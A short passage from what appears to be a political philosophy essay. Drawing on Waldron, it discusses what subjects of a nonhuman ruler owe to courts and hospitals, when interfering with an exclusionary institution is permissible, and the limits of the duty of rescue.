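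Similar reasons would apply to courts and hospitals. Waldron imagines a rich playboy who bribes foreign judges just to show how corrupt their legal system is. A nonhuman ruler's subject who forged evidence in its courts for fun would do the same wrong, whether that wrong is against justice or simply against the people who lose their cases. She need not leave the ruler in place, though. Waldron allows that people whose claims an institution ignores may sometimes interfere with it to bring about one that includes them. She might organize a strike for the right to vote, but she should not cut off a hospital's electricity to make her point.

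Finally, people have a duty to rescue others when doing so requires little sacrifice. If a fire crew needs more water pressure, a farmer should turn off his pump for the afternoon, whether the ruler or a child asks him to. He does not have to let his orchard die to save a neighbor's shed. If the ruler demands that, the duty of rescue does not require him to obey, but fairness might if his neighbors had let their own trees die to save his house the year before.
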